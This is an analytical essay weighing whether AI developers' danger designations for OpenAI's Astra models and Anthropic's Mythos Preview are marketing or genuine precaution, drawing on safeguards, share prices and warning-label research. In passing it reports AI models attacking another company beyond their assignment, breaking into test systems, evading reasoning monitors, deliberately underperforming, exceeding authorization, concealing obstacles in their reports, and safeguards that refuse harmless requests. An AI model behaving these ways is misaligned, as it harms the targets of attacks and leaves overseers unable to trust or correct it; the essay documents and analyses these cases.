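OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". A spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was several weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and the company had then taken extra time on safety. The two-week training pause was thus mainly a response to the attack, and OpenAI would probably have paused even if Astra had been a weaker model. The pause is therefore poor evidence of what the company would sacrifice for a designation alone.

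Other safeguards and computing use did result from Astra's rating. After 7 August OpenAI extended its monitoring from training and testing to every use of Astra with tools, encrypted the stored versions of the model, and required a set of behaviour tests before staff could use it widely. At launch it also began monitoring customers' sessions in which Astra used tools, which OpenAI said took significant computing power. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours, or nearly 23 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip.

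The safeguards interrupted customers' work. OpenAI expected "more friction than we ultimately intend", and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) warned that the safeguards could slow or stop work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users could review a flagged action and continue, but a task running through another company's software would end. The biology safeguards also became less precise. SecureBio found that Astra answered 95.3% of harmless biology requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

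Hugging Face had already run into such refusals when it tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the July attack, and it switched to an open-weight Chinese model. Tighter safeguards on Astra would lead more defenders to do the same until OpenAI had vetted them.

The friction did provide some protection. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini inferred that it still complied with 8.5% of improper requests. But OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models and had switched off its other safeguards for the test, so ordinary misuse should succeed less often. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got help with exploits, and it added defences against them. It also warned that its monitor runs while the model works, so a harmful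 action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

Inquiries by Congress and regulators added legal work and unwelcome attention. These burdens are hard to attribute to the designation, since investigators had a real break-in to ask about regardless of how OpenAI classified Astra.

OpenAI's 2025 framework seemed to require the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified a standard for such models. OpenAI paused only some of Astra's training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. In mid-August it was still promising to revise the framework. On 1 September it set out the safeguards that a Critical model needs, in the same post in which it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient.

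A defender of OpenAI could answer that the duty to halt began only when the company declared the threshold crossed, by which time it had the safeguards. Like the similar defence of Anthropic over ASL-4, that reading is weak because it rewards a company for staying unsure whether a threshold has been crossed.

### A warning that followed an attack

In 2019 critics could object that OpenAI had no evidence of harm from GPT-2. By August 2026 OpenAI's agents had planned and carried out an attack on another company, and OpenAI did not learn of it until a week later. The company had urgent reasons to tighten its controls and did not need to invent a danger to get attention. If the Astra designation was pure advertising, it is unclear why OpenAI would choose that moment to remind people what its models could do.

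The attack is much weaker evidence for the Critical rating, because Astra took no part in it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, carried it out with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Sol's role shows that a model rated below Critical, OpenAI's top threshold, can already help do real harm.

The harm in July also came from inside OpenAI. The limit on advanced cyber functions, which customers noticed, guards mainly against malicious users. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, which implies that the danger lay in how it tested models rather than in its products. Its new rules for isolating and monitoring internal work addressed that failure far more directly than the restricted release did.

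A company that has just failed in public has a different reason to advertise: to show that its next product is safer. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". It built a test based on the July attack, giving models very hard tasks and the chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

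OpenAI qualified this six days after launch, adding to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Later in September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release Astra, tested without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assignment. The claims about Astra's good behaviour therefore look more like advertising than the claims about its hacking skill do. They helped repair OpenAI's reputation and rested on tests that OpenAI had designed.

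Yet OpenAI also gave prominence to unflattering findings. In its launch-day summary, it admitted that Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read, was a less reliable guide to its conduct than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. This was a damaging admission because OpenAI's case for releasing a Critical model relied partly on that monitoring.

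### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It did so because of the model's shortcomings, not because the model was too capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quoted the company's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

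OpenAI told the public that an unreleased model might be too good at hacking the day after it began to suspect this. It also found that another unreleased model did not reliably follow its instructions, but the public learned of that from a newspaper. A reputation for hacking skill can attract security customers and investors, whereas an agent that exceeds its authority and misreports what it did is hard to sell.

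The explanation may be innocent. OpenAI's framework has thresholds for dangerous capabilities but none for unreliability, so no rule prompted an announcement, and companies often abandon products without telling anyone. Announcing a leap in hacking ability also lets software makers prepare. But the models behind the July attack had gone beyond their assignment, so outsiders had at least as much reason to hear about a model with the same weakness as about a leap in hacking ability, even if OpenAI kept that model in its laboratory. OpenAI was not hiding the subject altogether, since it had by then disclosed other incidents in which its test models reached outside systems.

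The shelving is also among the best evidence that OpenAI's caution was real. The company gave up a planned release of its flagship for reasons that brought it no prestige, and it had no replacement for almost two months. During the autumn it also paused training of its most capable systems again, and Bloomberg reported that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. Etzioni's 2019 distinction between holding a model back and making a fuss about it fits here. OpenAI held back both versions of Astra to some degree, but OpenAI itself made a fuss only about the version whose danger reflected a strength.

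### The second Critical launch

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. It rated both Critical in cybersecurity, eight weeks after treating GPT-6 Sol as only High. Developers could now use a Critical model for $2 per million input tokens, and the new Astra cost 20% less than the first Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI systems.

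OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised "a new standard for professional work". Cybersecurity was the fifth of its seven headings, after office documents, web design and code style. In September, OpenAI had published a separate post on the Critical rating before launch and put the rating at the top of its safety summary. The label was becoming routine, as ASL-3 had for Anthropic's larger models.

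On recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra fully succeeded in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5%, both well above the first Astra. Neither could defeat a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's tests remained unsolved. OpenAI tightened the default limits in response, and Infobae reported that the company admitted the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for the cybersecurity work it permits. A security team choosing by the published results would have found the older model more helpful, an odd outcome for a label meant to attract such buyers.

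The reliability problem that had sunk GPT-6.1 Astra had not gone away either. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers in a section headed "Blocker Deception". They also resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz praised the company for plainly reporting the self-improvement rating and the weaker jailbreak resistance, but he did not expect the protections to be enough "if it mattered most". He was particularly worried that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than its predecessor in some tests.

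At the start of December, about two weeks after the launch, the UK AI Security Institute published its own evidence on the two Astra models. Its researchers had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with encrypted internal traffic and no deliberately planted weakness. The model had to obtain an encrypted copy of the system administrator's password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A successful run cost a median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

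This is the closest that outside evidence has come to the other half of the Critical definition, which concerns planning and carrying out a whole attack on a hardened target. It falls short because a setup error started the models further inside the network than the institute had intended, so they did not have to break in, although they had no login details. The network also had no real users and no security staff watching for intruders. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that the institute still thought the results probably understated what the models could do, and that its head had expected the defences to hold for months.

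The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards for the test. OpenAI replied that the public version had stricter limits and that customers needed separate verification for its cybersecurity functions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought the simulated network was probably better protected than many real ones, and urged organisations to retire outdated systems and disconnect any that do not need the internet.

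## How the press, investors, buyers and governments react to danger announcements

If developers announce danger to make their models look stronger, the tactic should affect press coverage, share prices, sales and requests for access. People reacted strongly to several announcements in 2025 and 2026, but it is much harder to tell what they were reacting to.

### Separating the warning from the launch

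Developers rarely publish a designation on its own. Anthropic announced the dangers of Claude Mythos Preview together with record coding scores, a list of famous partners and a claim to have found thousands of software flaws. Any of these might have impressed a company that signed a contract with Anthropic the following week.

Economists measure how investors respond to news with an event study. *Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures* (2025), which applies the method to company reports, defines the abnormal return in the usual way, as a share's actual return minus the return it would have earned if the event had not happened. Researchers have to estimate the second figure, often from the share's past relationship with the whole market. Suppose a share usually rises 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If it rises 6.2% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return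 is 5%.

That 5% would be the effect of everything the company published that day, and ordinary launches have an effect too. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ranked companies by how closely their share prices followed growth in the use of AI models. Around releases by leading developers, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. After adjustment for other known influences on returns, the gap was 0.9% and only weakly statistically significant. The effect of a warning would be whatever designated launches added to this gap.

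*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) separates the price reactions to launches that happen close together, using a regression that can count one trading day toward several releases. This works because two launches rarely cover exactly the same trading days. A danger designation and a benchmark score announced in the same post always do, so price data from that launch cannot separate their effects.

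Researchers could try to separate the effect of a danger warning from the effect of the model's capabilities by comparing designated launches with undesignated ones that had similar benchmark gains, though there are few of either. They could also study warnings that a company issued before it had anything to sell. OpenAI's post of 7 August 2026 about GPT-6 Astra comes close, because it contained no scores and the model was not on sale, but investors could still learn from it that OpenAI had a much stronger model. The surest method would be an experiment in which buyers read the same product page with or without the warning.

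### Cybersecurity shares

Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in April 2026, so the price evidence comes from other companies, mainly cybersecurity firms. On 7 April, Anthropic named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as partners in Project Glasswing. CrowdStrike's shares rose 6.2% that day, their biggest gain in over six months, and Palo Alto's rose nearly 5%, according to *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*, an article on the share-trading platform Webull. These rises could suggest that a warning about a dangerous model had excited investors.

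But the same shares had fallen by 7% and 6% in a single session in late March, when Fortune first reported that the model existed. Kumaresan (2026) wrote in *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* that the details had come from an unsecured data cache, and that two other security companies, Okta and Zscaler, had also fallen. Investors therefore heard about a dangerous model twice within two weeks, selling the first time and buying the second. The most obvious difference is that by April they knew CrowdStrike and Palo Alto had access to the model. Ignoring the days in between, the two moves together left both shares about 1% below their price before the leak.

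A launch without a danger warning moved these shares even more. On 20 February, Anthropic had announced Claude Code Security, a tool that scans code for flaws. Within four days CrowdStrike lost nearly 17%, Okta 13% and Palo Alto 8.6%, Webull reported. B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) attributed the falls to fears that AI tools would disrupt the industry. Investors seem to have been asking whether AI would replace the companies' products or make customers need them more, and a dangerous model could do either. During the March fall, the investment bank Stephens argued that models like Mythos might increase threats rather than reduce the need for security.

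The warning looks more profitable over a longer period. *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector* credited the model with raising CrowdStrike's and Palo Alto's share prices by more than 70% each between April and the end of May. But many other things can move a share price in two months, and earlier falls had lowered both companies' starting prices. The rise was also uneven, and CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported another fall after the Glasswing announcement. Joseph Gallo, an analyst at the bank Jefferies, thought investors had got "a little over their skis", because the benefits of AI would take years to arrive.

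These are raw price changes, with no expected return subtracted. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) did run what it called an exploratory event study of AI news from early 2026, including an Anthropic announcement in January. Its clearest result was that on 24 February the companies whose revenue AI threatened most directly had the sharpest losses. Trading volume rose almost as much among the control companies as among the affected service vendors (0.70 and 0.73 on a logarithmic scale). Either the news had affected the controls too, or something else was moving the market that day. Any study of 7 April would have the same problem.

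### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's sales grew quickly before it warned the public about Mythos, so that growth is not evidence that the warning attracted buyers. Its revenue run rate, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year, was $14 billion in February 2026 and had passed $30 billion by 6 April, the day before the Mythos announcement. News of Mythos leaked at the end of March, but that was too late to explain growth that began in February.

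At the same pace, the run rate would have passed $60 billion by early June even without the warning. To credit the warning with that second doubling, one would have to show that sales growth would otherwise have slowed. It might well have, because few companies keep doubling every two months as they grow. The figures are consistent with the warning having no effect or a large positive one.

Mythos Preview itself could have added little revenue at first. Even if partners had paid for the full $100 million of usage that Anthropic offered free, that would have been about 0.3% of $30 billion. Any large effect would have had to come from customers who read about Mythos Preview and bought another Claude model. Anthropic could check its own records for this, for example by comparing new customers who mentioned Mythos with those who did not, but outsiders cannot.

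### Demand for restricted access

Organisations wanted the model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that IBM joined Project Glasswing on 19 May and that Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries on 2 June. Mosk's main findings suggest that the model was useful, though a sceptic could attribute the demand to the appeal of an exclusive product.

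Mosk compared the flaws publicly disclosed by 13 large American organisations with early access with those disclosed by Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. After the launch, the organisations with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the excluded companies, an increase of about 36 flaws a month per organisation. They fixed flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of their flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points after the launch.

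The partners' disclosures had already nearly doubled in March, while they were using the model privately. They had therefore tried it before agreeing to appear in the announcement, and they were interested because of what it did for them. This doesn't apply to the organisations that joined later, which had seen both the warning and the partners' results. Anthropic chose the first participants, and its free credits may account for some of the gain.

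Restricting access gave the partners something to advertise. After the launch, Palo Alto's chief executive, Nikesh Arora, wrote on LinkedIn that defenders would have "the superior stack", CRN reported. On 30 April, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it was adding Claude Opus 4.7 to its products and described itself as a verified participant in Anthropic's access programme and "among the select cybersecurity partners" using the model. Security companies could now show their customers that they had passed Anthropic's checks, a commercial benefit that an ordinary launch would not have produced.

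### Officials, banks and the press

Within days of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks to warn them about the model. *A Model Too Powerful to Release* (Forrest, 2026), a New York Law Journal column, lists Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo among the banks and mentions a separate call with technology executives. The governor of the Bank of England said the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (quoted by Mosk).

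The meetings gave Anthropic publicity it could not have bought, and the bankers who attended were potential customers. The meetings are weaker evidence that the warning was accurate, because financial regulators have to prepare for threats that may never materialise. Waiting for proof that attackers could use such a model against a bank would have been reckless.

Government attention also cost Anthropic sales, because export controls in June led it to switch off Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks. A company that announces a danger to impress governments cannot control how they respond.

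*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk by topic and tested whether companies' exposure to each topic affected their returns. The results differed by topic. One measure closely tracked news about governance and regulation, and high values tended to signal more attention from policymakers and less uncertainty about policy. News of a dangerous model may therefore affect share prices partly through what investors expect governments to do.

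A warning can persuade an expert reader that a model is strong. Forrest, a former judge who advises companies on AI, wrote in a column that the existence of a model "too powerful for public release" had disproved the idea that AI was hype. Anthropic had said that it lacked the safeguards for a general release. The two statements are related, since a weaker model would need weaker safeguards, but Forrest treats the restriction as a measure of the model's power. *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector* likewise described a model "deemed too powerful to release".

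Forrest cited both the restriction and the flaws that the model had found as evidence. She advised protecting critical systems and continuing to test any powerful model for compliance, which would make a client more careful about buying one. Gary Marcus and other sceptics had drawn the opposite conclusion.

### Experiments on warning labels

Psychologists have studied whether warnings attract people, mostly in studies of entertainment. In the best-known work, Brad Bushman and Angela Stack compared two predictions in 1996 about labels on violent television programmes. A label might put viewers off by implying harm ("tainted fruit") or attract them by challenging their freedom to watch ("forbidden fruit").

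Bushman and Stack gave American college students one-paragraph descriptions of 12 fictitious films, some with warnings. Wren, in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*, summarises their three experiments, in which warnings increased interest in violent films, especially when they came from the US Surgeon General. The effect was particularly strong among people who tend to resist being told what to do. Films with a label advising viewers to use discretion attracted more interest than films with a label that only mentioned violence.

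A designation differs from these labels in most of the ways that mattered. It comes from the seller, and it usually describes a danger without advising customers to stay away, so it resembles the weaker, informative label. A restricted release is more like a prohibition. *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012) describes the related commodity theory, which predicts that people value a thing more when it is hard to get. This could explain some of the public's fascination with Mythos Preview. It doesn't explain well why a bank would pay for the model, since the bank's security staff have to justify the expense to colleagues who care about results.

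Gosselt and colleagues also doubted that warnings make products more attractive outside the laboratory. Bushman and Stack had printed their warnings in capital letters between asterisks and described each film only briefly, so the warning dominated what the students saw. Gosselt and colleagues showed 657 Dutch schoolchildren real DVD and game covers, with or without the usual small symbols for age limits, violence, sex and bad language. The symbols did not make the products more attractive. An earlier study found that ordinary warning labels on real album covers made the albums less attractive.

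Business buyers have much more information than a cover provides. They can read benchmarks, talk to other customers and try a model on their own work, so the Dutch result is probably a better guide to their behaviour than the American one. They are also generally past the age at which warnings attract people most. According to Gosselt and colleagues, a review of earlier experiments found that the attraction grew from age 8 to about 22 and then declined.

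*Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (2013) is more relevant to AI launches because it studied advertisements that put a product's benefits and dangers in the same message. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope showed people in Israel an advertisement with or without a warning, and varied the time between the advertisement and the purchase, delivery or judgement of the product.

| Product and measure | Timing | With warning | Without warning |
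|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, average packs ordered | Delivery within 24 hours | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Cigarettes, average packs ordered | Delivery in three months | 5.16 | 0.87 |
| Artificial sweetener, average packages ordered | Offer made at once | 0.33 | 5.50 |
| Artificial sweetener, average packages ordered | Offer made two weeks later | 2.92 | 0.80 |
| Hair-loss medicine, attractiveness out of 7 | Rated at once | 3.17 | 4.29 |
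| Hair-loss medicine, attractiveness out of 7 | Rated two weeks later | 4.94 | 3.35 |

The warning reduced sales at first and increased them after a delay. Steinhart and colleagues explained that admitting a drawback makes an advertisement seem more honest, and that over time people pay less attention to the particular side effect and more to their general impression that the seller can be trusted. In the hair-loss study, people who had seen the warning rated the advertisement more trustworthy after two weeks (4.88 compared with 3.35), though not immediately. A fourth study, of a medicine for erectile dysfunction, also linked trust to the product's appeal. The 23 marketing professors whom the researchers asked about the cigarette advertisement expected, on average, the opposite of what happened.

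The studies were small. The cigarette experiment had only about 18 people in each group, and the orders varied so much that a few heavy buyers could have produced the high average. The delayed orders also look large partly because people who saw no warning bought far fewer packs when they had to wait.

Business purchasing involves a similar delay, since a company may read a launch post in April and sign a contract in July. If the effect carries over, it would benefit developers by making them look honest rather than by making their models look powerful. It should apply best to biological warnings, where the danger is a side effect for most customers. In cybersecurity, customers are often paying for the dangerous capability itself, so forgetting the details of the warning would also mean forgetting a reason to buy. However, a company would normally review a supplier again before signing, which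 should bring the risks back to mind.

### Experiments on messages about AI

Research on AI itself has mostly measured public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 American and British participants, most of them American. Some read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its benefits or about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a control group read no headlines.

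The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The question asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each harm, so the ratings don't separate the two.

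This result is good evidence that frightening news makes AI seem more dangerous, but weak evidence that it makes a product seem better. Someone could believe that AI might escape human control without thinking it is any better at spreadsheet work. The headlines did not promote a particular company's model, and nobody had to spend money, so the result suggests only that such news might influence business buyers' general impressions.

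Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test a different objection, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher. People in every group of that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

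In a later experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about AI's competence. They gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles on the dangers of AI and compared their views before and after reading. The views changed substantially, whereas other participants, who read neutral articles, were hardly affected by whether the wording made AI sound human. But only one of the five sets of questions asked whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. The others concerned blame for harms, loss of human control, safety testing and AI's effect on society, so much of the change could have been fear rather than admiration. Participants also answered immediately after reading, when Steinhart and colleagues would expect a warning to be most discouraging.

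Warnings do not necessarily put off people who already use a product. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), 45 people used chatbots with a tool that pointed out risks such as invented facts and flattery. Afterwards, 38 of them said they had become more cautious but still found AI useful, and their overall trust did not measurably change. This setting is closer to how a company's employees would encounter a warning. But the tool warned about everyday errors, while a company considering a model rated Critical has to think about attackers and blocked requests.

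Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings about harms close to daily life, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise public concern more effectively than warnings about extinction. If so, a developer that wanted to frighten the public would do better to warn about unemployment than about pathogens. The result is less useful for predicting how buyers react, because a manager who expects a model to replace staff may see it as a way to save money.

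None of this research measures how warnings affect institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result concerns individuals, so it doesn't settle whether talk of catastrophe influences funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The bank meetings of April 2026 suggest that it can, since one company's announcement took up the time of the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve. It is unknown whether this left them less time for other problems with AI.

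## The marketing explanation and the precautionary explanation

The marketing explanation is that developers announce danger mainly because it makes their products look powerful. The precautionary explanation is that they are unsure of the risk and want safeguards in place before release. If warnings no longer impressed anyone, a developer motivated by marketing would stop issuing them, while one motivated by caution would continue even at a loss. Even a perfect study of how buyers react to warnings would not be enough to determine developers' motives, because a warning can attract customers unintentionally.

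### Danger as a sales pitch

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype", which critics of AI companies often use. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes his definition of it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was describing university researchers. In his account, the worst of them take executives' sensational promises about a new technology and recast them as risks. Whether readers hear that a machine will cure every disease or that it will end the world, they learn that it is extraordinarily powerful. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained in 2024 that such researchers would rather study the latest fashionable technology than the ones already causing harm.

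Vinsel's idea of criti-hype is an awkward fit for dangerous-capability designations, because the company selling the model writes the criticism. The criti-hype comes from whoever repeats it, as when OpenAI was unsure whether ChatGPT agent could aid bioweapon development and a Fortune headline said that it could. Vinsel's idea also concerns how a claim spreads, so calling a claim criti-hype does not show that it is false. The UK AI Security Institute repeated some of Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview, but only after running its own tests.

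The linguist Emily Bender objects that the companies' warnings are claims of power they have not substantiated. Her criticism was true of OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 in February 2019 and largely true of the "thousands" of software flaws that Anthropic counted in April 2026, but it does not fit the evidence for GPT-6 Astra well.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI, argues that if people come to see AI as an almost supernatural danger, they will feel helpless, and the companies that made it will look like the only ones able to protect them. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale fits her argument. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and suggested that it was the best placed to deal with them. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds a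 similar move in a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who criticised unnamed AI leaders for talking like prophets and then made sweeping predictions of his own. The paper finds a shorter version in Sam Altman's writing.

Vallor's argument explains the rhetoric better than it explains the designations. A company trying to look like the only possible protector had little reason to admit, as Anthropic did in April, that it lacked the safeguards needed for a general release, or to let a government institute publish the attacks that got past its defences.

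Other critics suspect that the laboratories are seeking favourable regulation. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that talk of catastrophe supports demands for licences, limits based on computing power and expensive compliance procedures. Depending on their design, such rules could favour the established laboratories over small firms and open-source projects. The paper also argues that this talk distracts from present conflicts over electricity, water, labour and copyright, though the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this.

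The regulatory argument is plausible but hard to test. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on the largest developers, but it could still favor them, because a company with billions in revenue can afford a compliance department that a start-up cannot. But governments also do things that no lobbyist would ask for, such as putting export controls on Claude Fable 5, and a company that wanted protective rules could lobby for them without designating any particular product as having dangerous capabilities.

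In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus gives the bluntest version of the marketing explanation, reducing the whole history since 2019 to "Scare, hype, release." He notes that some of the same people were behind the GPT-2 post and the Mythos announcement, and that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the second. The pattern is real, but an honest staged release follows the same sequence. Marcus therefore needs to show that the company went on to sell what it had warned about, which Anthropic mostly did not do with Claude Fable 5.

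Rivals have also made accusations of hype. Axios reported that in the same week Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", a leaked memo from OpenAI's chief revenue officer alleged that Anthropic had overstated its revenue run rate by billions. A company risks little by accusing a competitor of exaggeration, so the accusation is weak evidence too.

The marketing explanation doesn't require anyone to lie. A developer can sincerely believe a model is dangerous and still choose which true facts go in the headline, brief a journalist who will drop the caveats, and leave a misquotation uncorrected. Defenders of the precautionary explanation have to answer this version of the argument.

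### Danger as a reason to hold back

The first argument for the precautionary explanation is that the companies wrote the thresholds long before they had anything to sell under them. Anthropic published its policy 20 months before it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI published its framework 19 months before it designated ChatGPT agent. If they had wanted labels that would impress buyers, they could have chosen something customers pay for, such as programming, instead of help with making anthrax. However, both companies have since rewritten their thresholds, and both judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one, so the early commitments restrained them less than the dates suggest.

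Safeguards also cost money, and a company earns nothing from a model it withholds. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued that Anthropic's decision not to sell Mythos Preview was expensive. Anthropic's revenue run rate had risen from $9 billion at the end of December 2025 to $30 billion about three months later, which he took as a rough measure of how useful its existing models were. He reasoned that if a much stronger model earned in proportion to its usefulness, it could push the run rate into the hundreds of billions.

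His critics replied that he had not explained where the figure came from, that AI companies sell usage below cost, and that Anthropic might have been building interest in a model that was not ready, with a share sale approaching. They have a point about cost. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and had operating expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing power to train and run its models. But a company has already spent the training money by the time a model is finished, so withholding the model loses money unless serving customers costs more than they pay.

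Wiblin's conclusion doesn't depend on his figure. If Mythos Preview would have added only $10 billion to Anthropic's annual sales, restricting it for the nine weeks before Fable 5 came out would have cost about $1.7 billion in sales, far more than the $100 million in free credits. The better objection is that Anthropic may have been short of computing power, in which case the restriction cost only the difference between what Mythos Preview and Claude Opus could earn on the same chips.

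Defenders of the companies also point to what they publish against their own interest. Companies that sell software to businesses do not usually release long documents describing how their products might be used for mass murder, or admit training mistakes that no outsider could have found. This is a fair point, although the admissions may do the companies little harm. The few people who read the documents tend to be specialists, who think better of a company for making these admissions.

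The last argument on this side is that waiting for proof of harm is a worse error than protecting a harmless model. The proof would be people who had already been harmed, and a company cannot take back a capability that thousands of people have already used. Suppose, for illustration, that protecting a harmless model wastes $50 million and that leaving a dangerous one unprotected does $1 billion of harm on average. If the safeguards work, a developer should apply them whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 5%, so it would be right to designate even a model it thought was 90% likely to be harmless.

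By this arithmetic, a large enough imagined harm justifies almost any warning. If the harm is $100 billion, the developer should designate at a probability of 0.05%, a threshold that practically every model would meet. The argument therefore supports precaution only where the developer has evidence for both numbers. It also leaves out the harm to other people, such as biologists whose ordinary questions go unanswered and defenders who switch to an unrestricted model in the middle of an attack.

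### When a weak developer would bluff

*The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper on AI systems that misstate their own confidence, summarises economists' standard account of when to believe a speaker who has something to gain. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's classic model (1982), an informed sender talks to an uninformed receiver and faces no penalty for lying. The further apart their interests are, the less the message conveys, until it conveys nothing. A developer would like buyers to think its model is strong whether or not it is, so an announcement made without such a penalty should tell them very little. In later models that include a penalty for lying, messages can carry information again.

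A simple version of this applies to designations. Suppose a developer with an ordinary model is tempted to announce that the model may be dangerous. The developer will abstain only if the gain from looking strong is less than the cost of the safeguards it must install plus the expected penalty for being found out, which is the probability of exposure multiplied by the resulting loss. If the developer also restricts the release, the lost sales add to the cost. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars. The gain is 100 in every row, and exposure would cost the developer 200.

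| Situation | Safeguards | Sales given up | Expected penalty | Total cost | Does bluffing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement with little outside testing | 20 | 0 | 20 (10% chance) | 40 | Yes |
| Independent testers examine the model | 20 | 0 | 120 (60% chance) | 140 | No |
| Restricted release, little outside testing | 20 | 70 | 20 (10% chance) | 110 | No |
| The same restriction, but the developer lacks the chips to serve more customers | 20 | 0 | 20 (10% chance) | 40 | Yes |

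Outside testing and real restrictions make it unprofitable for a developer to exaggerate a model's dangerous capabilities. A delay that a computing shortage would have forced anyway has no such effect, because the developer loses no sales it could have made. The argument over Mythos Preview therefore depends heavily on whether Anthropic was short of computing capacity in April 2026, which remains unresolved.

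The gain is the least certain number. The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. A warning that raised that valuation by 0.1 per cent would be worth $2 billion to shareholders, far more than any cost in the table. But a warning could also lower the valuation. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road Research told the newspaper that investors should worry about what misbehaving models mean for the company's ability to grow, and that those paying attention "have every reason to question that path." If he is right, a developer with an ordinary model would not bluff even if bluffing cost nothing.

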